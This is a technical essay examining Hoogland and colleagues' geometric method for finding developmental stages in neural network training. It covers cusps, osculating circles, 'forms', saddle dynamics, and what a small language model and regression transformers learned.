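At the vertex, the centre of the osculating circle stops and reverses, which gives the evolute a sharp point, or cusp, that is often much easier to see than the vertex itself. Hoogland and colleagues describe the cusp as pointing to the vertex and use it to read off the circle's centre. They don't give a threshold for how closely the circles must bunch together, so finding a vertex is partly a visual judgement.

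The method is also sensitive to noise. A vertex is a point where the curvature stops changing, and the rate of change of curvature depends on the third derivatives of the PC scores. For a feature of height $A$ that lasts for a time $L$, the third derivative is roughly $A/L^3$. Ripples in the remaining noise that are a tenth as long need only a thousandth of the height to produce an equally large third derivative. Two curves that look the same can therefore have very different evolutes, and Hoogland and colleagues have to smooth the scores heavily before drawing the evolute.

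### Cusps

An osculating circle requires a curve that is moving. At a cusp, the velocity is zero for an instant, and the curve can leave in a completely different direction without any jump in its velocity. The standard example is

$$\gamma(t) = (t^2,\ t^3).$$

The first coordinate decreases to zero and rises again, while the second keeps increasing. The curve comes in along one branch, stops at a sharp point at the origin, and leaves along the other branch.

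Hoogland and colleagues want to treat a cusp as a vertex whose circle has shrunk to a point. In Lemma B.3, Hoogland and colleagues state that a curve has contact of order 4 with this circle of radius zero if and only if its velocity and acceleration are both zero. The standard cusp is a counterexample. Its acceleration at the origin is (2, 0), but its squared distance from the cusp is

$$D(t) = t^4 + t^6 ,$$

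which has contact of order 4. Zero velocity is enough. The proof goes wrong by setting the fourth derivative of $D$ to zero as well, although contact of order 4 involves only the first three. If the acceleration were also zero, $D$ would start with a term in $t^6$ and the contact would have order at least 6.

The mistake makes little practical difference, because the researchers look for sharp points in the plots rather than testing for zero acceleration. Neither zero velocity nor zero acceleration guarantees a sharp point. For the curve $(t^3, 2t^3)$, both are zero at $t = 0$, but the curve only pauses before continuing along the same straight line.

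### Two definitions of a form

The formal definition of a form applies to the trajectory in the essential subspace, which has three dimensions in the 2024 paper. A form is a time $t_0$ together with a point $Q$ such that, at $t_0$, the trajectory has contact of order 4 with a sphere centered at $Q$.

If $Q$ were the list of correct answers in the regression task, $D$, the squared distance from $Q$, would be the total squared error on the recorded predictions. Contact of order 4 would then mean that this error was almost constant for a while. For a form, $Q$ can be any point in the essential subspace and need not be a correct answer or the output of any checkpoint.

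The researchers find forms using an operational definition based on the three plots of PC pairs. At time $t_0$, each plot must show either a cusp or a vertex. The centre of a vertex is the centre of its osculating circle, and the centre of a cusp is the cusp itself. The centres must also agree across the plots, meaning that a single point $Q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ projects to the centre in each one.

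Hoogland and colleagues prove that a form in the operational sense is always a form in the formal sense. For three components, adding the squared distances in the three plots counts each coordinate twice, so the sum is twice the squared distance in three dimensions. If the first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero in every plot, they are also zero in three dimensions. The converse does not hold, and the two definitions select very different times.

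### The formal definition fits almost every time

In three dimensions, setting the first three derivatives of $D$ to zero gives

$$(\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma' = 0,$$
$$(\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma'' = -\|\gamma'\|^2,$$
$$(\gamma - Q)\cdot\gamma''' = -3\,\gamma'\cdot\gamma'' .$$

These three linear equations in the three coordinates of $Q$ have exactly one solution whenever $\gamma'$, $\gamma''$ and $\gamma'''$ are linearly independent. The solution is the centre of the osculating sphere, the sphere that best fits the curve at that point.

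The curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ illustrates this. At $t = 0$ the equations give $Q = (0, 1/2, 0)$, and the squared distance is $1/4 + t^4 + t^6$. At $t = 1$, where nothing special happens, they give $Q = (20, -25, 12)$. With $u = t - 1$, the squared distance from this point is

$$D = 1158 + 16u^4 + 6u^5 + u^6 ,$$

which again has contact of order 4. The same calculation works at every other time, so every point of this curve is a form in the formal sense.

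For a plane curve, $Q$ has two coordinates and must satisfy three equations, so a solution is exceptional. In three dimensions there are as many coordinates as equations, and in four or more there are more coordinates than equations. The natural counterpart of a vertex in three dimensions is contact of order 5, which again gives one more equation than there are coordinates. This could repair the formal definition, but locating such points would involve fourth derivatives and be even more sensitive to noise.

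This weakens Hoogland and colleagues' check, which takes a flat stretch in the unsmoothed checkpoints' distance from $Q$ as evidence for a form. A smooth trajectory has a suitable $Q$ at almost any time, and its distance from that $Q$ within the essential subspace will be flat for a while. A flat stretch would be informative only if it lasted much longer than those the same calculation gives at other times.

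### An exact operational form stops the curve

The operational definition has the opposite problem. Write $\gamma_k$ for the score on component $k$ and let $d_k = (\gamma_k - q_k)^2$. A vertex or cusp in the plot of components $i$ and $j$ means that the first three derivatives of $d_i + d_j$ are zero. Because all three plots share one $Q$, they can be combined:

$$2d_1 = (d_1 + d_2) + (d_1 + d_3) - (d_2 + d_3).$$

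The first three derivatives of $d_1$ must therefore be zero, and the same is true of $d_2$ and $d_3$. For every component, the first two derivatives give

$$(\gamma_k - q_k)\,\gamma_k' = 0,$$
$$(\gamma_k')^2 + (\gamma_k - q_k)\,\gamma_k'' = 0 .$$

If $\gamma_k$ differs from $q_k$, the first equation makes the velocity $\gamma_k'$ zero. If $\gamma_k$ equals $q_k$, the second equation reduces to $(\gamma_k')^2 = 0$, so the velocity is again zero. Either way, all three scores are momentarily still, so the trajectory stops in the essential subspace.

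Hoogland and colleagues propose forms as an alternative to points where the whole trajectory stops, but their operational conditions can be met exactly only at such points. An ordinary vertex cannot be part of an exact form, because its osculating circle requires the curve to be moving there. They say that they see no point where the whole trajectory stops, although some of its projections have cusps.

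Dropping the shared centre would avoid this conclusion. The definition would then require a vertex or cusp in each of the three plots at the same time, each with its own centre. That would still be an unusual coincidence, but it would no longer identify a single point in function space, and the formal definition would not follow from it.

### A cusp in one plot and vertices in the other two

The paper illustrates the idea with the regression network. Near the boundary between the second and third stages, it reports a cusp in the plot of PC1 against PC2 and vertices in the other two plots. PC1 and PC2 are both turning there, while PC3 keeps changing.

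A simple curve with these features is

$$\text{PC1} = t^2, \qquad \text{PC2} = 2t^2, \qquad \text{PC3} = \epsilon t .$$

In the plot of PC1 against PC2, the point moves in along a straight line, stops at the origin and goes back the same way. The other two plots show parabolas, each with a vertex at $t = 0$. The three plots then give these centres:

| Plot | Feature at $t = 0$ | Centre |
|---|---|---|
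| PC1 and PC2 | sharp reversal | PC1 = 0, PC2 = 0 |
| PC1 and PC3 | vertex | PC1 = $\epsilon^2/2$, PC3 = 0 |
| PC2 and PC3 | vertex | PC2 = $\epsilon^2/4$, PC3 = 0 |

The sharp reversal requires $q_1 = 0$, but the vertex in PC1 and PC3 requires $q_1 = \epsilon^2/2$. The two values differ by exactly the radius of the osculating circle. With $\epsilon = 1$, this difference is half the distance that PC1 covers between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and would be obvious in a plot. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is half a per cent of that distance, and the centres would appear to coincide.

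The sharp point in this example is a reversal along a line, unlike the cusp of $(t^2, t^3)$. If PC3 keeps changing, the other two scores can be written as functions of it. A score's plot against PC3 then has a vertex at the score's turning point only if the score has no cubic term in PC3. If this holds for both PC1 and PC2, their plot must go out and back along one line, at least to third order. An ordinary cusp would rule out an exact vertex in at least one of the other plots. The regression network's three features can therefore only be approximate, even without requiring a shared centre.

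A cusp in one plot doesn't show that the full trajectory has a sharp corner. The plot of PC1 against PC2 leaves out PC3. If a smooth curve moves parallel to the PC3 axis for an instant, its PC1 and PC2 coordinates stop changing, and the plot can have a cusp there. For example, the smooth curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ becomes the standard cusp $(t^2, t^3)$ when its first coordinate is dropped.

### How the 2024 paper checks its forms

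Hoogland and colleagues recognise that the pairwise conditions are very restrictive. In Appendix B.6, they derive both equations above, along with a third for the next derivative, and describe forms as "rigid objects" whose constraints can serve as a test. They then check the first equation. They read it as a choice: at the time of a form, each score must either be at a turning point or equal the corresponding coordinate of $Q$. For the scores without a nearby turning point, they compare the two values:

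| Network | Training step | Score | Value on the trajectory | Coordinate of $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression | 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language | 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |

The agreement is good, since the largest difference is 10 units and the language model's PC1 score ranges over about 400 units. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the forms largely determine the overall shape of the trajectory, because they fix the times of many turning points and some of the scores' values.

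They don't apply the second equation, which requires zero velocity even when a score equals its coordinate of $Q$. Every score in the table fails this condition, because the table lists only scores with no nearby turning point. At step 34,500, for example, PC3 matches its coordinate exactly but has nonzero velocity.

The geometry also makes the matches less surprising. If PC1 and PC2 turn at the same time while PC3 keeps moving, the curve in the plot of PC1 against PC3 moves along the PC3 axis at that moment. The centre of the osculating circle lies at right angles to this motion, so it has the same PC3 score as the point on the curve, whether or not that point is a vertex. In the first four rows of the table, two scores turn and one keeps moving, so a close match mainly confirms that the two turns nearly coincide and that the researchers read the centres accurately.

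At step 17,700 of the language model's training, only PC3 has a nearby turning point. The equations would then place the centre for PC1 and PC2 on the trajectory, but the reported values place it 10 units away. This distance is small on the scale of the plot and is consistent with a tight bend, but not with an exact form.

The simultaneous turns still need an explanation, because the scores of a random walk with equal steps don't turn at the same time. The forms compactly describe turns that nearly coincide in these networks, though the stronger claim about a shared centre holds only approximately.

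### What an approximate form can mean

If PC1 turns while PC3 keeps moving, the error in the shared centre is the radius $R$, which is the square of PC3's speed divided by PC1's acceleration. A small error means the trajectory turns sharply in at least those two dimensions. A curve whose velocity changes gradually must slow down to turn sharply, so the trajectory may come close to the stop that the exact conditions require. The network's outputs could still be changing along directions outside the essential subspace.

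Smoothing can produce part of this slowdown. Suppose the outputs move at constant speed and make an abrupt right-angle turn. After smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, the curve passes the corner at 71 per cent of its original speed. Its radius of curvature there is about 0.9 times the distance that the outputs cover in one standard deviation of the kernel. If the outputs instead reverse direction, the smoothed curve stops for an instant. A near-stop in the smoothed trajectory can therefore occur when the outputs change direction abruptly without slowing down.

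Such a corner could explain an observed form, and a change in what the network is learning could produce such a corner. A broad, gradual bend that happens to line up with a principal component could also explain the form. For example, when a point moves steadily around a large circle in PC1 and PC3, the plot of PC1 against PC2 shows the circle edge-on. The point then seems to reverse sharply whenever PC1 reaches a maximum or minimum, an effect that comes more from the viewing direction than from the motion.

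A nearly constant distance from $Q$ is not enough to tell whether the trajectory is circling $Q$ at a steady speed, which is how Hoogland and colleagues describe the flat stretches, or has almost stopped some way from $Q$.

Speed and curvature in three dimensions are more informative because they don't depend on how the axes are rotated. A researcher can calculate them from the three PC scores and check whether they are unusual at the time of a form. Rotating the axes within the essential subspace gives a similar test. A tight corner in the trajectory will appear as a sharp bend at about the same time from most viewing directions, while an apparent cusp caused by accidental alignment with one component will move to a different time or disappear.

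## Why a turning point might mark the end of a stage

A bend in the developmental trajectory marks a stage boundary only if something about learning makes the network change direction there. The usual explanation comes from the theory of systems that always move downhill. Hoogland and colleagues doubt that this explanation fits language models and propose instead that the network first learns an easy but imperfect solution and then moves past it.

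### Pauses at critical points

A gradient system moves in the direction in which some function, called its potential, falls fastest. Training with very small steps and no noise is such a system, with the loss as its potential:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla \ell(w)$$

At a critical point the gradient is zero, and the system would stay there forever. Many critical points are saddles, where the potential rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, the potential $V = \tfrac12(y^2 - x^2)$ has a saddle at the origin. A system that starts at $y = 1$ with a tiny $x_0$ follows

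$$x = x_0\,e^{t}, \qquad y = e^{-t}.$$

A path that passes near a saddle point comes in along the $y$ axis, makes nearly a right-angled turn and leaves along the $x$ axis. It takes 4.6 units of time to reach $x = 1$ starting from $x_0 = 0.01$, and 9.2 starting from $x_0 = 0.0001$. It moves most slowly at the turn, so the potential is flattest where the path bends. If training passes one saddle after another, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the saddles are natural boundaries between stages.

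*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses this pattern to explain why networks often learn simple solutions before complex ones. The theory covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, and counts a solution as simple if a few hidden units are enough to express it. Other results are narrower. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that two-layer networks learn the relevant input variables in sequence, but only for one class of functions and with extra assumptions about training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about how training leaves the first saddle and suggests that more saddles follow.

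Biologists use a related picture for developing cells, based on catastrophe theory, in which the mathematician René Thom classified how critical points can appear, merge or vanish as outside conditions change. The simplest case is the potential $V = x^3/3 + cx$, which has a valley and a peak when $c$ is negative. They meet when $c$ reaches zero and then disappear, so a ball resting in the valley rolls away. Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, apply this kind of geometry to Waddington's landscape. In such models each valley is a cell type, and chemical signals reshape the landscape until the cell's valley vanishes or its route downhill switches to another valley. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* cautions that researchers have analysed relatively few systems this way, so it is unclear whether the short list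 of typical changes is sufficient.

Hoogland and colleagues took the word "form" from Thom, who used it for critical points. But the analogy with training is loose, because signals change the landscape under a cell, while a network moves across a fixed landscape, the average loss over all possible data.

### Why the language model does not seem to pause

A network that passes close to a saddle should show a plateau in its loss. The language model's test loss has no clear plateaus, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the same of larger models. But the regression network's loss does show the ends of the first two stages, so the standard picture may describe part of its training.

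As a working hypothesis, they suggest that at a stage boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data. The average loss keeps falling because the network is still learning about other inputs. They illustrate this with a toy model.

### An easy solution first

Let $f_w$ be the network's outputs, $f^*$ the correct ones and $J$ a subset of the recorded inputs. A heuristic $f_\alpha$ is a set of answers on $J$ that is not optimal but is easy for the network to move towards. In the regression task, for instance, predicting zero could play this role. "Easy" has a definite meaning here:

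$$\big|\langle f_\alpha - f_w,\ \nabla_w f_w\rangle_J\big| \gg \big|\langle f^* - f_\alpha,\ \nabla_w f_w\rangle_J\big|$$

The brackets denote a sum over the inputs in $J$, and $\nabla_w f_w$ is how the outputs change with each weight. The left side is the pull on the weights towards the heuristic, and the right side is the pull towards fitting what the heuristic gets wrong.

This definition does not require saying what makes a solution simple, which is useful because *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) finds several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent. There is also some evidence that networks learn easy solutions first. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for a network's early progress, before it learned more complex functions.

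On $J$, the error $f_w - f^*$ is the sum of $f_w - f_\alpha$ and $f_\alpha - f^*$. If the loss is the total squared error, its gradient therefore splits exactly into three parts:

$$\nabla \ell = \nabla E_\alpha + \nabla S_\alpha + R$$

- $E_\alpha = \|f_w - f_\alpha\|_J^2$ is the squared distance from the heuristic on $J$.
- $S_\alpha$ is the squared error on all the other inputs.
- $R = 2\langle f_\alpha - f^*,\ \nabla_w f_w\rangle_J$ is the remainder, which the definition of a heuristic makes small.

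Hoogland and colleagues then assume that $E_\alpha$ changes quickly and $S_\alpha$ slowly. At first the network mostly learns the heuristic. At some time $t_0$ it has nothing left to learn from the heuristic, and $E_\alpha$ reaches a minimum. $S_\alpha$ is still falling, so the loss does not plateau, and the path bends away from the heuristic. They call $E_\alpha$ the form potential because in this model the heuristic is the centre of a form.

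Suppose $J$ has two outputs, both starting at 0, with correct answers (1, 1) and the heuristic (1, 0). If the network learns the first output 100 times as fast as the second, then in suitable units of time

$$E_\alpha = e^{-2t} + \big(1 - e^{-0.01t}\big)^2 .$$

This falls from 1 to about 0.002 near $t = 4$, then slowly rises as the network learns the second output. Just before the path reaches (1, 0), it turns towards (1, 1).

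The example also reveals a gap in the argument. In a linear model with these learning speeds, the pull towards the heuristic starts out ten times as strong as the remainder, which the toy model neglects. The two are equal by $t = 2.3$, and at the minimum of $E_\alpha$ the remainder is about five times stronger and pulls the network away. In general, if the gradient of $E_\alpha$ is zero at $t_0$, either the condition that defines a heuristic fails there or learning on the remaining inputs exactly cancels the progress towards the heuristic.

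### The assumption of a quartic minimum

An ordinary minimum of $E_\alpha$ is quadratic, but a form requires a quartic minimum, where the first three derivatives vanish. Hoogland and colleagues assume this rather than deriving it from the rest of the model.

The assumption is demanding, because in the toy model the heuristic fixes the centre in advance. With $\gamma$ for the path of the outputs on $J$, half the second derivative of $E_\alpha$ is

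$$\|\gamma'\|^2 + (\gamma - f_\alpha)\cdot\gamma'' .$$

If the outputs are moving, the second derivative can be zero only when their acceleration has a component towards the heuristic, as on a path that curves around the heuristic. In the two-output example, the heuristic lies on the outer side of the corner, so the second derivative is positive and the minimum is quadratic. A network that heads for one solution and then turns towards a better one will often follow a similar path. Its outputs might curve around the heuristic if other inputs kept them at a distance, but the model provides no reason to expect this.

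The flat stretches that Hoogland and colleagues measured around their forms do not settle the matter. In the example, $E_\alpha$ stays below about 1 per cent of its starting value from $t = 2.3$ to $t = 10.5$ simply because the network reaches the form quickly and leaves it slowly. Even a truly quartic minimum would concern only the outputs on $J$, whereas the developmental trajectory uses all the recorded inputs, including those on which the network is still improving.

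### From the output curve to the loss

For squared error, the geometry of the outputs has an exact link to the geometry of the loss. If the weights follow a path $w(t)$ and the recorded outputs follow $\gamma(t)$, then

$$\|\gamma(t) - f^*\|^2 = \ell(w(t)).$$

A level set of the loss is a set of weight settings with equal loss. Because both sides are the same function of time, the weight path has the same order of contact with a level set as the output curve has with a sphere around the correct answers. As the number of inputs grows, this link extends to the average loss over the whole data distribution.

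Under exact gradient descent with tiny steps, however, this link says little about turns, since

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = -\|\nabla \ell\|^2 .$$

The right side is zero only at a critical point. Anywhere else, the weight path crosses the level sets at right angles, which is contact of order 1. A form centred on the correct answers would therefore require a critical point, but Hoogland and colleagues introduced forms to avoid relying on critical points. Noise and momentum loosen this restriction. For any other centre, the same identity holds with the form potential in place of the loss, but the form potential is at best one part of the loss.

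The language model's cross-entropy loss has no such link. With only two possible tokens, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct token's logit minus the other one. This loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so there is no finite set of correct logits to put at the centre of a sphere. For the 2024 regression network, the link is incomplete because nine tenths of the recorded outputs do not count towards the loss.

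Hoogland and colleagues justify the method empirically, saying that the stages it finds make sense in light of other measurements of behaviour and internal structure. They write that it "remains unclear" why the method works without critical points of the loss.

In the later version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues motivate stage boundaries by an analogy with Bayesian inference. With $n$ data samples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weight space where, roughly,

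$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

is lowest, with $\lambda$ as the LLC. As $n$ grows, the favoured region can change suddenly to one with a lower loss and a higher LLC. But $n$ counts samples, not training steps, and the formula doesn't predict the shape of an output curve.

### Would learning in sequence be enough?

Some simplified networks can be solved exactly, and stages appear in their solutions without any heuristic. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli studied one such type, deep linear networks, in a 2019 paper on semantic development. These networks learn the modes of the data, which are independent patterns of variation, one after another, from strongest to weakest.

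Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, found the same behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single linear attention head, trained on in-context regression. They assumed that the inputs and tasks share the same modes, so each mode develops separately. Its strength $a$ obeys

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(1 - \frac{a}{a_\infty}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta P s^2},$$

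where $a_\infty$ is its final strength, $\eta$ the learning rate, $P$ the number of training tasks and $s$ the variance of the inputs along that mode. The solution is an S-shaped curve that only rises. Halving $s$ makes learning four times slower.

Suppose each mode starts at a thousandth of its final strength. The first mode reaches 90 per cent of its final strength after about 4.6 of its time units $\tau$. A mode with half the variance doesn't reach 10 per cent until 9.4, so there is a plateau in between. If the second mode's variance is only a tenth smaller, it reaches 10 per cent before the first is half learned, and the plateau disappears. The language model's smooth loss is therefore evidence against well-separated saddles, but the modes could still be learned in sequence.

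Whether stages appear may depend on how the network stores its weights. An attention head uses key and query weights to decide which positions to attend to. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that merging these weights into one matrix gives a single abrupt drop in the loss. With separate matrices, the network passes from saddle to saddle and uses more and more principal components of the inputs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes this as a process in which unused heads align with the strongest component that no active head has captured, and then the network fits a regression along it.

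Learning in sequence is enough to produce turns. Suppose a network learns three modes one after another, each at a steady rate and for an equal time, and that they change the outputs by equal amounts in directions at right angles to each other. The outputs then move along three edges of a cube, and PCA gives these scores:

| Score | First mode | Second mode | Third mode | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
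| PC1 | rises | rises | rises | 77% |
| PC2 | rises | constant | falls | 15% |
| PC3 | rises | falls | rises | 8% |

PC3 turns exactly at the two stage boundaries, even though the strength of every mode only increases. All three plots of PC pairs have a corner at each boundary, and after smoothing these corners could look much like forms. The PC3 turns come one third and two thirds of the way through training. PC3 of a random walk with equal steps also turns at these times, so timing alone couldn't distinguish staged learning from a random walk in this case.

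A minimum in the form potential is not evidence for the heuristic model either. A network that has learned only the first mode is at a partial solution, and it then moves away, so its distance from that solution falls and then rises. Two modes that affect a prediction in opposite directions could also make it improve and later get worse. The heuristic model is a stronger claim because it requires the network to be drawn to a particular solution and later abandon it. To test this, a researcher would have to identify the solution independently of the curve and measure the network's distance from it, as Carroll and colleagues did with ridge regression in their regression transformers.

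## What the curves showed in a small language model and in regression transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tested behaviour and internal structure separately to find out what their networks were learning without relying on the curves. They used the LLC to divide each training run into five stages and looked for changes in the test results during each one. The tests show fairly clearly what each network learned and in what order. The curves are harder to interpret, and the language model's variance is spread over the components much as a random walk's would be.

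### The two networks

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feed-forward layers that most transformers place between attention layers. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on about 5 billion tokens from part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used a single seed and kept the learning rate constant, so a change in learning rate can't explain a turn in the model's curve.

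The regression network also has two layers, with four attention heads each, and it does have feed-forward layers. It has 51,717 weights and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 new sequences per step. Its learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell. That peak could cause a turn in the curve, but none of the reported forms is close to it.

The five regression runs used different seeds, and most of the detailed results come from seed 1. According to an appendix, the regression models started from the same initial weights and differed in their tasks. If that applies to these five runs, they are less independent than their different seeds suggest.

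### What the language model learned

| Training steps | Main change | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns bigrams | 2.33 |
| 900–6,500 | Starts using positions, learns common *n*-grams | 1.22 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form | 0.18 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | 0.40 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | 0.34 |

For the bigram test, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token followed each other token in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the network's predictions at 5,000 fixed positions. The cross-entropy was lowest at step 900, only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible. After that, the predictions moved away from the bigram frequencies, as expected if the network had begun to use earlier tokens.

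Longer *n*-grams require information about order. To see when the network began to use this information, the researchers set the positional embedding to zero and measured the loss again. Before step 900 this made almost no difference, but afterwards the loss was clearly higher without the embedding.

The researchers also collected 1,000 common *n*-grams of each length and compared the loss on the last token with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. For three- and four-grams, the ratio of ordinary loss to *n*-gram loss rose to several times its baseline during the second stage, so the network was improving faster on these sequences than on ordinary text. The *n*-grams came from splitting longer entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier language model, so the test mainly measures how well the network completes words and other common strings.

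The tests for the induction circuit used random tokens, so familiar word patterns could not affect the results. The score for previous-token heads measured the attention from the last token of a sequence to the token before it. This score began to rise in two first-layer heads after step 6,500.

The test for induction heads used sequences with token A followed by B in the first half and A again in the second half. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head at the second A attends to the earlier pair. The paper's main text gives the target as B, which fits the mechanism, but an appendix gives it as the first A. The scores of two second-layer heads began to rise in the fourth stage, and the network's advantage on later tokens grew in the same period.

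A one-layer version of the model gives some support for the early part of this sequence. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, it came closest to the bigram frequencies, began to benefit from the positional embedding and started to improve on *n*-grams. The bigram stage may be less distinct in models with larger vocabularies, because each bigram is rarer.

In the later version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues compare the sequence with what Olsson and colleagues found in fully trained models of increasing depth. Models without attention layers learned bigrams, and one-layer models learned skip-trigrams, in which an earlier, not necessarily adjacent token helps predict the next one. Two-layer models could form induction heads. A single two-layer network seems to go through a similar progression during training.

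The induction circuit is the best-understood change in the run, but about four fifths of the total fall in loss came in the first 6,500 steps, before the circuit's attention patterns appeared.

### What the regression network learned

In the first 1,000 steps, the regression network learned to predict values close to zero whatever the input. Zero is the best prediction for a network that ignores the earlier examples. The network's mean squared prediction fell to 0.1 shortly after this stage ended, below the data's noise variance of 0.125.

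Hoogland and colleagues also trained networks on finite sets of tasks, whose average may not be exactly zero. These networks came closer to the average task's predictions than to predictions of zero, which suggests that they learned the average task. They are not an exact replication, because they were trained with a higher maximum learning rate and accidentally lacked one of the usual matrices after the attention heads.

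A network that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 4.125, of which 4 comes from the task and 0.125 from noise. The loss fell most between steps 1,000 and 40,000, dropping by 2.21 as the network learned to use the earlier examples.

The researchers tracked this with two scores, which measure the improvement from the first prediction in a sequence to the fourth, and from the fourth to the eighth. Roughly, the first score reflects how well the network identifies the task from a few examples, and the second reflects how well it refines its estimate with more. At the start of this stage, the network got better at the early predictions but temporarily worse at the later ones. From about step 23,000, the second score was stable, but the first kept improving until the end of training.

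Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12. The network continued to improve on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. The researchers measured this by drawing inputs from wider distributions than in training, using a gain parameter to set the spread. From about step 23,000 to step 80,000, the network's predictions for the largest inputs moved towards zero. From about step 75,000 to step 130,000, they moved away from zero again, and performance deteriorated for gains above about 3. Performance on unusually large task vectors, by contrast, kept improving.

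The 2024 paper calls this change "overfitting", in inverted commas. The network cannot have memorised repeated examples, because there were none. Hoogland and colleagues describe the change more clearly in the later version, where they say that the network specialises to its training distribution.

### Layer norm collapse

During the same two stages, many of the network's layer norm weights went to zero. Layer normalisation rescales activations to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the activation's variation doesn't reach the next layer.

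The collapse was strongest in the final layer norm, which has 64 weights and feeds the matrix that produces the outputs. Many of that matrix's weights collapsed too, so the network's prediction came to depend on a handful of activations. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000, the collapse spread to earlier layer norms, especially the one before the first attention layer. Training used neither weight decay nor dropout, two common ways of pushing networks towards simpler solutions. Hoogland and colleagues therefore regard the collapse as an example of implicit regularisation, a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from the optimiser or the architecture.

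The estimated LLC falls during these stages, and the collapse may partly explain why. If a layer norm weight is exactly zero, changing the weights that multiply that activation in the next matrix adds only a constant offset, which the biases can absorb. Each of those weights can have contributed at most 1/2 to the LLC.

This count gives only a loose upper limit. Before the first attention layer, each activation feeds 192 weights, so a single exact zero could lower the LLC by as much as 96, but the estimated LLC fell by only 44 in the whole fourth stage. Many of the 192 weights probably mattered little to begin with, and a layer norm weight that is close to zero may still have an effect. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have established the link.

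### Cusps, vertices and turns in PC1

Hoogland and colleagues report two forms for the language model and four for the regression network. They describe the features in all three plots only for the regression network's second form, which has a cusp in PC1 and PC2. For the language model's first form, they describe a vertex in the plot of PC1 against PC2.

If two of the three scores turn together near a form, the plot of those two should have the sharpest point, while the third score smooths the bend in the other two plots.

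| Network | Step of the form | Scores that turn nearby | Plot where a sharp point is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | PC2, PC3 | PC2 and PC3 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC3 | none |
| Regression | 34,500 | PC1, PC2 | PC1 and PC2 |
| Regression | 106,100 | PC2, PC3 | PC2 and PC3 |
| Regression | 168,900 | PC1, PC3 | PC1 and PC3 |

The table omits the first regression form, at step 2,500, because the paper gives no coordinates for it.

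The turns in the regression network's PC1 are the clearest departure from a random walk. The PC1 score turns near step 34,500 at about 340, falls to 64 by step 106,100, and turns again near step 168,900 at about −50. In a high-dimensional random walk without a restoring force, PC1 never turns, however uneven the steps are. These turns are also far too large to be ripples left over after smoothing.

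The curves may still have little to do with the task, because nine tenths of the recorded outputs have no training target. The loss constrains only the predictions, so the other outputs can drift or shrink. When a weight in the final layer norm falls to zero, the corresponding activation no longer affects any of the five outputs at each position. The layer norm collapse began between steps 23,000 and 40,000, around the time of PC1's turn, so part of the later curve could come from the collapse's effect on the unused outputs. Repeating the PCA on the predictions alone would show how much of the turn remains.

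The even spacing of the checkpoints adds to this concern, because 92 per cent of them come after step 40,000, when only about 6 per cent of the total fall in loss remained.

### Comparing the explained variances with a random walk

The explained variances allow a rough comparison with the null hypothesis that the curve comes from a random walk:

| Trajectory | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
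| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression network | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| Random walk with equal steps | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |

The language model's principal components have shares of the variance close to those of a random walk, a process with no stages or preferred direction. Its first three components together hold slightly less of the variance than the random walk's. The low-dimensional curve alone is therefore not evidence that training follows a simple path.

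But similar shares of variance do not show that the training run is a random walk. A network that learns three equal modes one after another has shares of 77, 15 and 8 per cent, so a process made entirely of stages can have almost the same PC2 and PC3 shares as a random walk. The three percentages also don't show when the scores turn.

The timing makes the match with an equal-step walk look partly accidental. Such a walk would put the PC2 turn at step 25,000, whereas the language model's PC2 turns near step 7,000. A random walk with larger steps early on could turn that soon, but its shares would be different. In the extreme case, a walk makes all its movement in equal steps during a small fraction of the checkpoints at the start and then stands still. The average then lies almost at the end point, and the explained variance of component $k$ becomes

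$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2},$$

or 81, 9 and 3 per cent for the first three. Shrinking steps thus tend to raise PC1's share, while the language model's share is below 61 per cent. Random jitter in the outputs could lower it again, so a walk with shrinking steps and some jitter remains possible. The distances between successive checkpoints would help to settle this, but the paper does not report them.

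The turns near the two forms do not settle the question either. PC2 turns once and PC3 twice, as in a random walk, but the PC2 turn nearly coincides with the first PC3 turn, whereas in a random walk it falls between the two. The smoothing is wide enough to hide a gap of a few hundred steps between the PC2 turn and the first PC3 turn.

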